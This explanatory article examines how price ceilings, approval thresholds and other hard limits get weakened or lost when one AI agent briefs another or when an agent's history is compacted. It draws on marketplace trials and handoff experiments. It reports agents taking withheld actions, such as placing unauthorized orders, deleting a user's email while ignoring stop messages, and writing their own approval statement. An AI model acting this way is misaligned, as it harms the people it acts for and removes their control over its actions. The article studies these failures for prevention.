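# How price limits, budgets and other hard limits are lost when one AI agent briefs another to bargain or buy

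## What is a walk-away limit, and how does it reach the agent that bargains?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching, sending messages and paying, with little step-by-step direction from a person. People and firms have begun to use agents to buy, sell and bargain. The person or firm an agent acts for is called the principal, a term from economics and law. Principals normally set limits, such as a highest price, goods they will not accept, or a date. The walk-away limit is the price beyond which the principal would rather have no deal.

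Often, a general assistant hears those limits from the person and then passes the bargaining to a separate agent. This transfer is called the handoff, and the instructions the assistant writes for the second agent are called the brief. The second agent has no access to the earlier conversation. It works from the brief and what the seller tells it, so if the brief has the limit wrong, the agent can follow its instructions exactly and still agree to something the person had ruled out.

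According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents can work together efficiently as long as one can treat another like a tool, with well-defined inputs and outputs. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. A handoff from an assistant to a bargaining agent is the first, easier case, provided that the brief is well defined.

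No published study appears to directly measure how often one model alters a price limit when passing it to another. The closest evidence comes from experiments on handoffs, summaries, long lists of instructions and bargaining agents, and from a few trials in which people used agents in a market for real goods.

### Prices, limits and surplus

Suppose a buyer wants a particular laptop and will pay at most $480 including delivery. The buyer hopes to pay $420, wants to be asked before any deal above $450, refuses refurbished machines and needs the laptop by 12 June. The buyer tells all this to an assistant, which briefs a second agent to bargain with sellers.

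The $480 is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price a party would accept, which is the highest price for a buyer and the lowest for a seller. The $420 is the target price, the better price a party hopes for and bargains towards. The $450 is an approval threshold, above which the agent must ask the principal before agreeing.

The three figures set what the agent may do at each price. It can close the deal alone at up to $450, though it should still push towards $420. Between $450 and $480 it can bargain, but the buyer decides whether to accept. Above $480 it has to refuse, however good the rest of the offer looks.

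A hard limit is a condition that no deal may break, and a deal that breaks one is a breach. The hard limits in the example include the reservation price, the ban on refurbished machines and the date of 12 June. The target price is not a hard limit, so an agent that pays $440 misses the target but does not commit a breach.

Why does it matter whether the agent pays $480 or $430, if the buyer would accept both? The answer lies in where a reservation price comes from. Suppose that a shop down the road has the same laptop, new and in stock, for $480 delivered. The buyer can always go there. A bargained price of $480 is then worth exactly as much to the buyer as no bargain at all, and a price of $430 is worth $50 more. That difference is the surplus, the gap between the reservation price and the agreed price, which counts as a gain when the agreed price is the better one:

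- buyer's surplus = buyer's reservation price − agreed price
- seller's surplus = agreed price − seller's reservation price

If the seller would go as low as $400, the two surpluses add up to $80 at any price between $400 and $480, and bargaining only decides how the $80 is divided. At $420, the buyer gets $60 and the seller gets $20. At $480, the seller gets all $80, so the buyer's agent has kept to the limit but gained the buyer nothing. If the seller won't go below $500, no price suits both sides, and the buyer's agent should come back without a laptop.

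A budget, the most that an agent may spend, is easy to confuse with a reservation price because both are maximums, but either can be higher than the other. A firm might let its agent spend up to $600 on equipment when this laptop is worth only $480 to it. A deal at $520 would then be within budget but leave the firm $40 worse off than walking away. A freelance designer might value the laptop at $700 but have only $480 to spend, so a deal at $480 would use up the whole budget and still leave $220 of surplus. The buyer in the laptop example has set no separate budget, so $480 is the reservation price. If the assistant writes "budget: $480" in the brief, the second agent can't tell whether $480 is what the laptop is worth to the buyer or only what is available to spend.

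### Five ways a limit can change

The brief can lose or distort the $480 limit in at least five ways. The table gives an example wording for each, with a deal that the second agent could then accept while still following the brief. In every example, the brief has also lost the instruction to ask above $450.

| Change | Wording in the brief | A deal the wording allows | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
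| Omission | "Buy it new, by 12 June. Try for $420." | $510 delivered | $30 over the limit |
| Softening | "Ideally under $480 including delivery." | $495 delivered, two days sooner | $15 over the limit |
| Changed number | "Never pay more than $500 including delivery." | $498 delivered | $18 over the limit |
| Changed scope | "Never pay more than $480 for the laptop." | $475 plus $25 delivery | $20 over the limit |
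| Changed role | "Target price: $480 including delivery." | $480 delivered | Within the limit, no surplus |

Omission means leaving the limit out of the brief. If the limit is a price, any overspending shows on the receipt. A missing ban on refurbished machines is harder to catch because those machines are cheap. An agent that wasn't told about the ban and buys a refurbished machine for $390 has beaten the target by $30 and done well by every figure in its brief.

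Softening means restating a hard limit as a preference or a point to consider. A search of the brief for "480" will still find the number, but the agent no longer has to treat it as binding. An agent can weigh a preference against other benefits, such as faster delivery or a longer warranty, and a seller has every reason to offer those in exchange for another $15. A hard limit doesn't allow the agent to exceed the price in return for such benefits.

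The assistant can also pass on a limit that is too low. If it confuses the approval threshold with the ceiling and writes "at most $450", the second agent will reject a seller's final offer of $465, which would have left the buyer $15 better off and which the buyer would have accepted. Probably nobody will notice the loss, because no deal has broken a limit and the buyer hears only that the sellers were asking too much.

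A limit's scope is what its number covers. A price limit may or may not include delivery, sales tax or a compulsory accessory, and in an order for several units it may apply to each unit or to the whole order. Dates have a scope too. If "needs it by 12 June" becomes "order by 12 June", the laptop may arrive on the 16th. A change of scope can also make the approval threshold fail even if its number stays the same. If the second agent compares $450 with the price of the laptop alone, it will accept $440 plus $25 for delivery without asking, although the buyer pays $465.

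Of the five, only a changed role can lose the buyer money through a deal that respects the $480 limit. If a brief makes $480 the target, the agent has no reason to keep bargaining once a seller offers $480. A brief can also make the reverse mistake and turn the $420 target into a ceiling, so that the agent walks away from an offer of $430.

In four of the table's five rows, the second agent followed its brief exactly, and in the softened row it used the latitude that the word "ideally" gave it. Comparing the deal with the brief would therefore reveal little wrong. To find the error, someone has to compare the brief with what the buyer originally told the assistant. Experiments that give a limit directly to a bargaining agent and count how often it goes over are useful for testing whether the agent obeys its brief, but they start after these five errors would have occurred.

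If the approval threshold had still been intact, the agent would have had to ask the buyer before agreeing to any deal in the table. All five prices are above $450, even the $475 for the laptop without delivery.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) followed a chain of this kind from end to end with real people and belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers informed a custom system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. A Claude agent with that prompt then represented the person in a marketplace on the company's Slack.

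The marketplace software cycled through the agents at random. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. Once trading began, no agent consulted its principal and nobody signed off on deals, so the market had no approval thresholds. Anthropic added in a footnote that it does not recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.

The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants learned only after a survey which run was real, the one for which they would hand over the goods. In that run, one of the two that used only Opus, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

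In the comparison between models, people represented by the weaker agent got worse prices but didn't seem to notice. Across the 782 deals in all four runs, the median price was $12. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If people miss that difference, they are also unlikely to notice when their agent treats their maximum price as a target.

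The limits themselves are harder to trace, because the main account does not explain how the answers became prompts, or how much of each interview reached the prompt word for word. Two of the published exchanges give some evidence. In one, an employee named Mikaela had told Claude that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. Her agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and repeated the $5 condition to the seller's agent in the same message, so the number had not changed between the interview and the offer.

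In the other exchange, over the folding bike, the agent of an employee named Rowan advertised that it had "up to $100" for a bike. With Opus on both sides, the seller asked for about $75 and they settled at $65. Anthropic gave every participant $100, so that figure may have been Rowan's budget and not what a bike was worth to him. If so, his agent was bargaining with the wrong kind of maximum and had made it public. Anthropic does not report what Rowan had told the interviewer he would pay.

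The study did collect the data needed to look for breaches on the selling side. Sellers had minimum acceptable prices, and to judge the effect of bargaining style, Anthropic calculated how far each sale price was above the minimum, as a share of the gap between the minimum and the asking price. If a seller asks $40, would accept $20 and gets $30, the share is half. A sale below the minimum would give a negative share, so counting the negative shares would count the breaches. Anthropic's main account doesn't include that count, and neither does a blog post by dgallitelli that draws on the study's 11-page technical appendix and describes the same measure. According to the post, Anthropic has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot do the count themselves.

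Anthropic used the measure to test whether telling an agent to bargain hard helps. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the researchers allowed for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less either. The test concerned tone, so it does not show that the contents of a brief hardly matter. Unlike a minimum of $20, which the agent either keeps or breaks, an instruction to be tough leaves the agent to decide what toughness requires. Higher asking prices, which were numbers from the interview, did go along with higher sale prices, though part of the reason may be that people ask more for better things.

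In the experiment's best-known purchase, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard of the exact model he already owned. Anthropic treated this partly as a sign of how well Claude had guessed his taste, and connected it with the short interviews, which did not always draw out much detail. The case resembles the omitted exclusion in the laptop example, except that, as far as the published account goes, the man never told Claude that he had no use for a second snowboard. The limit was missing before any brief was written, so even a perfect copy of the interview would not have helped, but asking him before the purchase would have.

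Project Deal has other weaknesses as evidence about price limits, besides the missing count. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Some participants asked their agents to be generous, and one did not want co-workers to see him as a haggler. The median price was $12 and there were no professional sellers, so few agents can have faced serious pressure to exceed a ceiling.

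### Project Swap

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees across six offices each brought a book to give away. Each talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. *Project Swap* also added a check on how well the agent represented its principal. Participants and their agents separately ranked the same ten books by the participant's interest, and the researchers compared the two rankings across all 45 pairs of books. Agent and person agreed on 61% of the pairs, while random guessing would give about 50%.

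Anthropic called that surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but it is still not far above chance. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. The researchers also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

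The agents in Project Swap had to infer a whole set of tastes from a few remarks, and most of what they needed had never come up in the chat, so the 61% doesn't estimate how often a price limit would survive a handoff. The laptop buyer stated the $480 limit outright, and the assistant could copy that single figure into the brief unchanged, so it should come through far more reliably than a taste in novels. Unspoken limits are closer to the Project Swap case, such as a buyer's need for a particular keyboard layout that the buyer never thinks to mention.

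## How does a brief turn a firm limit into advice?

A brief can turn a limit into advice while keeping both its number and its scope. For example, the laptop buyer's assistant might write, "The buyer mentioned $480 including delivery, so keep that in mind when comparing offers."

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, distinguish between "semantic availability", which means the next agent can still find the information, and "operational preservation", which means the information has the same effect on that agent's actions as before. The $480 in the assistant's sentence is still available but no longer restricts anything.

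In their opening example, a company wants to send a vendor summary to an outside party before a deadline, but external sharing needs a security review, and the approval is missing. The reviewing agent notices this. The agent that writes the handoff also mentions it, but describes the approval as a formality that can follow later and should not hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledges that approval is still missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

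Even "never pay more than $480" is closer to a preference than to a hard limit if it exists only as text in a prompt. As *U-Define* (2026) points out, nothing guarantees that a model will obey such text.

### The four parts of a limit

Sun and colleagues describe a restriction by four fields, z = (s, q, o, f): the stop status, the condition still unmet, the person or role that can lift the restriction, and a safe fallback. The table gives these fields for the buyer's $480 ceiling and, for comparison, the $450 approval threshold.

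| Field | Ceiling of $480 | Approval threshold of $450 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status (s) | Do not buy above $480 including delivery | Do not accept an offer above $450 including delivery |
| Unmet condition (q) | The buyer has not agreed to pay more than $480 | The buyer has not approved this offer |
| Who can lift it (o) | Only the buyer | Only the buyer |
| Fallback (f) | Refuse, try other sellers, and if necessary come back without a laptop | Ask the buyer, and keep the offer open if possible |

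The threshold fits the scheme better than the ceiling does. All the restrictions that Sun and colleagues tested were pending something, usually an approval, and an offer of $465 is also pending approval. The ceiling isn't pending anything, because the buyer would rather walk away than pay $481. If the assistant fills in the condition carelessly ("approval above $480 still pending"), the second agent could conclude that approval is coming.

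The fallback makes clear to the agent that ending without a deal is an acceptable result. Without it, an agent sent to buy a laptop may treat every refusal as a failure.

The scheme has no separate field for what the number covers, so "including delivery" has to go in the stop status. An assistant could also fill in all four fields and still write $500 instead of $480. The scheme therefore helps prevent omission and softening, but does much less to prevent a wrong figure.

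### How the experiment worked

The tasks were synthetic office requests about restricted documents, customer-data exports, external sharing, policy exceptions, audit logs and the scope of approvals. Each had a goal, a restriction in force and a short list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. Sun and colleagues set all of this before any model wrote a handoff.

Each run had three stages. First, a reviewer with access to the full file identified the restriction. Under one of 14 conditions, a generator then wrote the handoff, which contained text, a recommended action and some status fields. Finally, an executor chose an action. It could see the handoff, the goal and various notes, some of which added pressure to finish, but not the policy record or the true state of the approval.

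The main experiment contains 1,296 such runs across six model configurations. In every run, the reviewer correctly identified the restriction and the permissions stayed the same, so neither a missed restriction nor a change in permissions can explain what went wrong later.

The researchers scored the handoff separately from the action. They counted a restriction as weakened if the generator presented it as a caveat, postponed it, left it out, or dropped a field that the next agent would need. They counted a forbidden action whenever the executor asked to do something that the original rules prohibited.

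Sun and colleagues scored the handoffs partly by the generator's own status flags and partly by matching words in the text. To check this scoring, they had five other models judge 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. By majority vote, the judges found that the restriction had lost its force in 90% of the transformed or only partly repaired handoffs, and in under 2% of those meant to preserve it. Their overall verdict agreed with the original scoring in 93% of cases. Agreement on who could lift the restriction was only 65%, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

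### Five ways to weaken a restriction

The conditions fall into five types of transformation. The laptop briefs below are invented examples, not taken from the experiment. All five still contain the number 480.

Compression means summarizing the restriction into a shorter handoff, which drops fields or turns an instruction to stop into a remark. For example, a compressed brief might read, "New laptop, delivered by 12 June. Target $420, $480 also mentioned." In one of the office tasks, the generator left out that the approval for one ticket was not transferable, and the resulting summary extended the approval to a clone of that ticket.

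The briefing agent can also fit the limit into an existing plan. It gives the plan or deadline first, then presents the limit as an adjustment to it. For example, the agent might write, "We order on Thursday so that it arrives by 12 June. Try to accommodate the $480 figure when choosing a seller." The second agent now has a fixed date and a flexible price, although the buyer was equally firm about both.

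An agent can create apparent consensus by repeating in the handoff that a step is low-risk or that everybody agrees. For example, it might write, "Everyone who has looked at this order is comfortable with going a few dollars over $480," even though the buyer may not be one of those people.

Passing the duty to ask on to the next agent, which Sun and colleagues call ownership deferral, can look like good practice. For example, a brief might read, "The buyer gave $480 at the outset. If an offer comes in higher, check whether that is still a concern." This calls for a check but doesn't identify anyone to ask, so the second agent can do the check alone and decide that $495 is close enough.

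The last family treats a precedent as current permission. For example, the briefing agent might write, "The buyer went to $510 for the previous laptop, so slightly over $480 should be fine." The buyer may have gone to $510 then, but has since set a new limit.

The table gives the main results from Sun and colleagues.

| How the generator wrote the handoff | Restrictions weakened | Forbidden actions |
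|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer of the restriction | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-step compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the fields' structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitting into a plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Fitting around a deadline | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Consensus framing | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Passing the duty to ask downstream | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Citing a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |

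Executors obeyed the restriction in all 336 direct-transfer runs, so they could follow it when they received it intact. The "multi-step" chains were simulated by one model, which wrote all the stages and the final handoff in a single response. They show what repeated shortening does to a text, but they don't test handoffs between separate agents.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Across all conditions, including the controls, Qwen3.5-397B weakened 16.2% of restrictions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened 70.4% with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on lowered DeepSeek's share of weakened restrictions to 64.8% but raised its rate of forbidden actions from 43.1% to 58.3%. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of restrictions and never took a forbidden action. A person choosing an agent therefore can't use the table to predict how often it will fail.

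### Why the two measures disagree

Multi-step compression damaged more handoffs than passing the duty downstream did, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. This is partly because a restriction is scored as weakened if a necessary field is missing, even when the brief still includes an instruction to stop. An executor can obey "do not send" without knowing who could approve the sending. The clearest example is compression that kept the field structure, which weakened more than a quarter of restrictions but led to no forbidden actions.

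The text that replaces the restriction probably matters too. Multi-step compression removed the stop status from 86.1% of handoffs but the fallback from only 54.2%, so nearly half still contained a safe action. When the generator passes the duty to the executor, it can also give the executor grounds for going ahead. In one published example, a note in the system's memory appeared to authorize the action. If a laptop brief says only "$480", the executor has to guess what the figure is for. Adding "check whether that is still a concern" invites the executor to decide the matter itself.

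Sun and colleagues did not isolate this second explanation. The two conditions also differ in format, number of runs and some scoring rules, so the gap between 60.8% and 31.9% is not an exact measure of how much worse deferral is.

The disagreement matters to anyone who audits purchases. In a separate comparison of summaries, a light summary weakened a quarter of the restrictions but caused no forbidden actions, while an ordinary handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs. An auditor who looked only at actions would have passed the light summaries as safe. In the laptop case, the purchase record won't show that the limit was softened as long as sellers happen to offer prices below $480.

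### Repairing the brief or checking the action

Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each through two executor routes, which gave 128 runs per version. Without repair, the executor recognized the restriction in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

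The four fields did not contribute equally. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, the rate of forbidden actions was 81.2% without repair. Adding only the stop status reduced it to zero, while adding only the fallback reduced it to 10.9%, only the responsible person to 21.9%, and only the unmet condition to 73.4%. So stating only that approval is missing did very little. "The buyer has not agreed to pay more than $480" is the same kind of statement, since the agent must still work out what to do, whereas "Do not buy above $480" is an explicit instruction.

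Two features of the set-up make these results look better than they otherwise would. The executors had standing instructions to treat an explicit stop as binding, which a bargaining agent in ordinary use may not have. The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback, so the handoff no longer recommended what the rules forbade. The zero was measured with the full repair, and the four statements alone might have done less well.

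The researchers also tried changing the executor's instructions while leaving the weakened handoffs as they were. A mild prompt to check for visible authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A strict authorization rule, a lookup in a simulated permission record, and an instruction to request human approval each cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still weakened afterwards, and the next agent could read them in that state.

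For the laptop buyer, such a check might prevent one purchase over the limit. The second agent would ask before paying $495, and the buyer would refuse. But if the order later fell through and a third agent took over with the same brief and no instruction to check, it would have no firm limit to follow. Sun and colleagues did not run a third agent, so this is an inference from the condition of the handoffs. The check also requires a reliable source. An agent that looks for authorization in a brief containing "ideally under $480" will find a preference instead of a firm limit.

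### How far the results carry over to prices

Most of the restrictions were missing approvals and none was a price, so they are better evidence about the $450 threshold than about the $480 ceiling. The tasks could not show how often a generator turns $480 into $500 or drops "including delivery". The executors also picked from a fixed list of actions, whereas a bargaining agent with a softened limit deals with a seller who gains from every dollar above it.

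The rates also depend on how the researchers built the conditions. They gave the generator a similar past case to introduce in the precedent condition, and required it to delegate the unresolved approval in the deferral condition. The 76.7% is therefore how often the restriction lost its force once an assistant had passed the duty to ask to a downstream agent. It doesn't measure how often assistants pass on that duty when nobody sets them up to.

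The executors' instructions matter just as much. Sun and colleagues told executors to treat the handoff as authoritative and to take the safe fallback if it contained an explicit stop or a duty to check for approval. They also told executors not to let caveats block action, so an executor was supposed to carry on once a generator had turned a stop into a caveat. A bargaining agent without the rule about caveats might hesitate at "the buyer would prefer to stay under $480", which could lower the rate of forbidden actions.

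A different kind of test suggests that vague wording still leads agents to break rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 48 computer tasks with the rules on permitted actions stated fully, ambiguously or not at all. Agents kept to the intended rules in 98.7% of runs when the rules were complete, 46.6% when they were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were missing. They finished the tasks about equally often in all three cases (77.0%, 72.3% and 77.5%), so a completed task gave little sign of whether the agent had broken the rules.

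Some of the ambiguous versions went further than "ideally". In a scheduling task, for example, the request banned clearly secret material but described the tools for reading personal profiles as resources for the job. The rules also concerned access to data and tools, not amounts of money. Still, one would expect the same order of results for the laptop. An agent given a softened limit would keep to it some of the time, and one that never received the limit would keep to it only by luck.

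The closest case to buying is a vendor-procurement task in *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Agents placed unauthorized binding orders in 80% of runs when the researchers had removed the restriction from a summary, and in none when it was left in.

### How often agents weaken a restriction without prompting

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use, because its agents write their own briefs and none of its conditions weakens the restrictions by design. Each of its 600 office tasks combines work the user wants with actions the user has withheld permission for. In one finance task, the agents must validate vendor payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue or post anything before the user approves. A separate model read the handoffs and judged whether the restriction was still intact when it reached the agents that did the work.

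Models differed in how often they weakened or lost the restriction. Averaged over eight ways of organizing the team, the rate was between about 1% and 7% for four of the models. It was 45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 47% when Sol led a team of workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Yet Nano on its own lost the restriction in only about 1% of runs, so a more capable model did not write safer briefs. Across all set-ups, 88% of the losses happened at the first handoff. In the laptop case, the first handoff, from the assistant to the bargaining agent, is the only one.

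The change in wording can be small. In one published case, a doctor asked for a cardiology note, drafted "for my signature before it goes back to the referrer". In a brief of about 1,700 characters, Sol told the team to mark the note for signature and review but did not tell them to hold it back, even though the instructions for supervisors required every brief to include a heading for the user's authorization boundary. A supervisor further down then passed on an empty message, and three workers in all sent the note to the referrer, released it to the patient portal and filed it in an outside record system. In the laptop example, the equivalent would be writing "prepare the order and mark it for the buyer's confirmation" instead of "do not order until the buyer confirms".

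As in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the rate of harmful actions did not closely follow the rate of damaged briefs. Teams of only Sol agents often lost the restriction but carried out a withheld action in at most 1.5% of tasks. When Sol led Nano workers in a hierarchy, the average rose to 24.9%, although Sol lost restrictions about as often as before. In the deepest hierarchy, teams running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out withheld actions in 23% of tasks, while the judge found a damaged restriction in only 1%, so in most of those tasks the agents violated a restriction that had come through the handoffs intact. An agent with no other source for its limits needs a good brief, but a good brief does not guarantee that the agent will stay within them.

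The 45% for Sol is less certain than the low rates. When people checked the labels, they disagreed mainly over handoffs where the wording was lost but no violation followed, and nearly all of Sol's losses are of that kind. It is also hard to say whether a price limit would be lost more or less often than the restrictions on these withheld actions. An assistant might find a single figure easier to copy than a condition about who signs what and when, but also easier to treat as approximate.

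### Constraint drift

Sun and colleagues study one transfer, from the agent that writes a handoff to the agent that acts on it. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat that transfer as part of a larger pattern they call constraint drift. A constraint drifts when it loses its force somewhere between the original instruction and the action it should govern. By their definition, a constraint has force if it is available when the agent acts, is tied to the authority the agent acts under, can be checked against what the action would do, and can be reconstructed afterwards.

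They list five forms of drift, which can overlap. Most of their examples come from coding agents, but all five have counterparts in the laptop purchase:

- Memory drift occurs when an agent stores or retrieves the constraint imprecisely. "Never above $480" becomes "around $480" in the assistant's notes, before it has written any brief.
- Authority drift widens the permission that an agent passes on. The next agent receives permission to close deals alone at up to $480 instead of $450.
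- Information-flow drift lets sensitive content reach someone who should not have it, as when the ceiling itself turns up in a message to the seller.
- Accountability drift leaves no usable record. The agent pays $495, and the log shows the payment but not what permitted it.
- Utility-induced drift comes from optimizing for success. If developers reward an agent for every deal it closes, it may learn to treat the ceiling as one cost among others.

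The wider view includes failures that a check of the brief would miss. Even if an assistant writes a flawless brief, the limit could later stop being binding because of training that rewards closing deals, or a payment record that nobody can trace back to the buyer's instruction. This view also shifts attention from wording to the system around the agents. Li and colleagues propose that software keep each critical constraint as a separate signed record, with a version, a scope and an expiry date, and check every critical action against it, as a spending control checks a payment.

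Their position paper mainly argues for this approach. Its one empirical part replays 4,979 recorded runs from an existing collection on privacy leaks. Filtering only the final output reduced leaks in that output from 27.2% to 2.9% of runs, but sensitive information still passed between agents in 68.8% of runs. Checking every recorded transfer cut the leaks between agents to 3.3%. The replay supports the claim that inspecting only the end result misses what happened on the way, which fits the findings on weakened handoffs. It did not test delegated authority, and the agents could not react to the checks, so it does not measure how often a price limit drifts.

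Li and colleagues also answer the objection that many human wishes are too vague to become formal records. They accept that some must stay in ordinary language or go to a person for review, and they ask for a formal version only where a constraint decides whether a critical action may go ahead. A price ceiling is one of the easier cases because a program can compare a delivered price with 480. If the same buyer also wanted "nothing that feels flimsy", the second agent would still have to rely on the words in its brief for that.

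## Why do limits disappear from summaries before the task does?

An agent can lose a limit even after receiving a perfect brief. Suppose the second agent spends two days writing to a dozen laptop sellers. Its language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called the context window. When the record of those messages nearly fills the window, the software that runs the agent replaces the record with a summary. Developers call this compaction.

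### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for shortening an agent's history. When the history reaches a threshold, typically 90–95% of the context window, the software asks the agent to summarize its work so far. It then starts a fresh context with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

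From then on, the agent is in much the same position as one that has just received a brief. It runs on the same model, but all it can see of the earlier conversation is the summary. A price limit in the system prompt would carry over unchanged, which would have protected any limits Anthropic put there for Project Deal. But a limit given in an ordinary message is lost unless the summary repeats it.

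Compaction usually shortens a text far more than a brief does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced histories of 100,000 tokens to summaries of a few hundred, an average ratio of 182 to one. The laptop buyer's conversation with the assistant might fill a page or two, so a brief has room for every instruction in it. Loss rates are therefore probably higher for compaction than for one short handoff.

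### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that she had lost some of her email because of compaction. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on a computer in her home. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It ignored three messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

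Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause is not certain either. In a reply reprinted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but may have missed some. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since she sent those after the compaction.

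Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a mailbox of 460 messages and an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 20 runs the agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each run five times from its summary, with neutral messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations.

Only 25 of the 100 continuations started from a summary that still contained the instruction to wait. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The size of this gap is uncertain because the figures come from only 20 different summaries, but its direction fits Yue's explanation.

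Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of cases from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining cases, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Yue's instruction is close to the laptop buyer's $450 threshold, because both let the agent prepare something but require a person to approve it.

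### Which instructions go missing

Salle and colleagues used ProgramBench to study what stays in a summary. In each ProgramBench task, an agent must rebuild an existing program from a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the existing program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Nothing repeats these rules later, but the prompt for the summary did ask the agent to include constraints that should persist.

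A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked which rules each summary still stated. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary in a run, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. One of the researchers also labeled 110 summaries without seeing the model's results, and the two sets of labels agreed closely. Where they differed, the model usually counted a rule as present and the researcher did not, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

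The models differed greatly:

| Model writing the summary | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These differences probably account for part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. At the lowest compaction threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The later summaries in the average therefore come mainly from the two GPT models, which left out more rules from the start.

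Salle and colleagues studied what happens when a person gives instructions along the way, using SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction and used a model to extract 269 constraints that were still in force at the time of compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. A second judge, a model from another company, put the loss at 24.5%.

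The agents lost only 6.2% of requirements about which features to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of exclusions, such as files they must not touch. Wang and colleagues also found that instructions about how to work were among the hardest to retain, although their tests used different models and constraints.

The laptop buyer's instructions would fall into several of these categories. "A new laptop by 12 June" describes what the agent should obtain, like a feature requirement. "No refurbished machines" is an exclusion, and "ask me above $450" is an instruction about how to work, so both belong to the categories with the largest losses. The $480 ceiling is harder to place because it is an exact value, which Salle and colleagues treat as a separate category, but also a boundary on what the agent may do.

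### What an agent needs in order to continue

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can't go on buying a laptop without knowing that it is buying one, but it can go on without knowing about the $480 ceiling, which it needs only to do the task correctly. If a seller asks for more than $480, nothing will stop the agent from continuing.

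A related explanation is that an agent can recover details of the task more easily than limits. A programming agent can reopen its files and see what it has built, so a feature missing from the summary may still be visible in the code. The files are much less likely to contain a ban on using the internet. The second agent's messages to sellers would similarly show the laptop model, the delivery date and the offers so far, but they may not mention the $480 ceiling if no seller has yet gone above it. The agent might also have left the ceiling out deliberately, since a buyer gains nothing by telling a seller the highest acceptable price.

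The hypothesis fits the results, but Salle and colleagues did not test it directly. They also mention that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, in which case the cheating would cause the loss rather than result from it.

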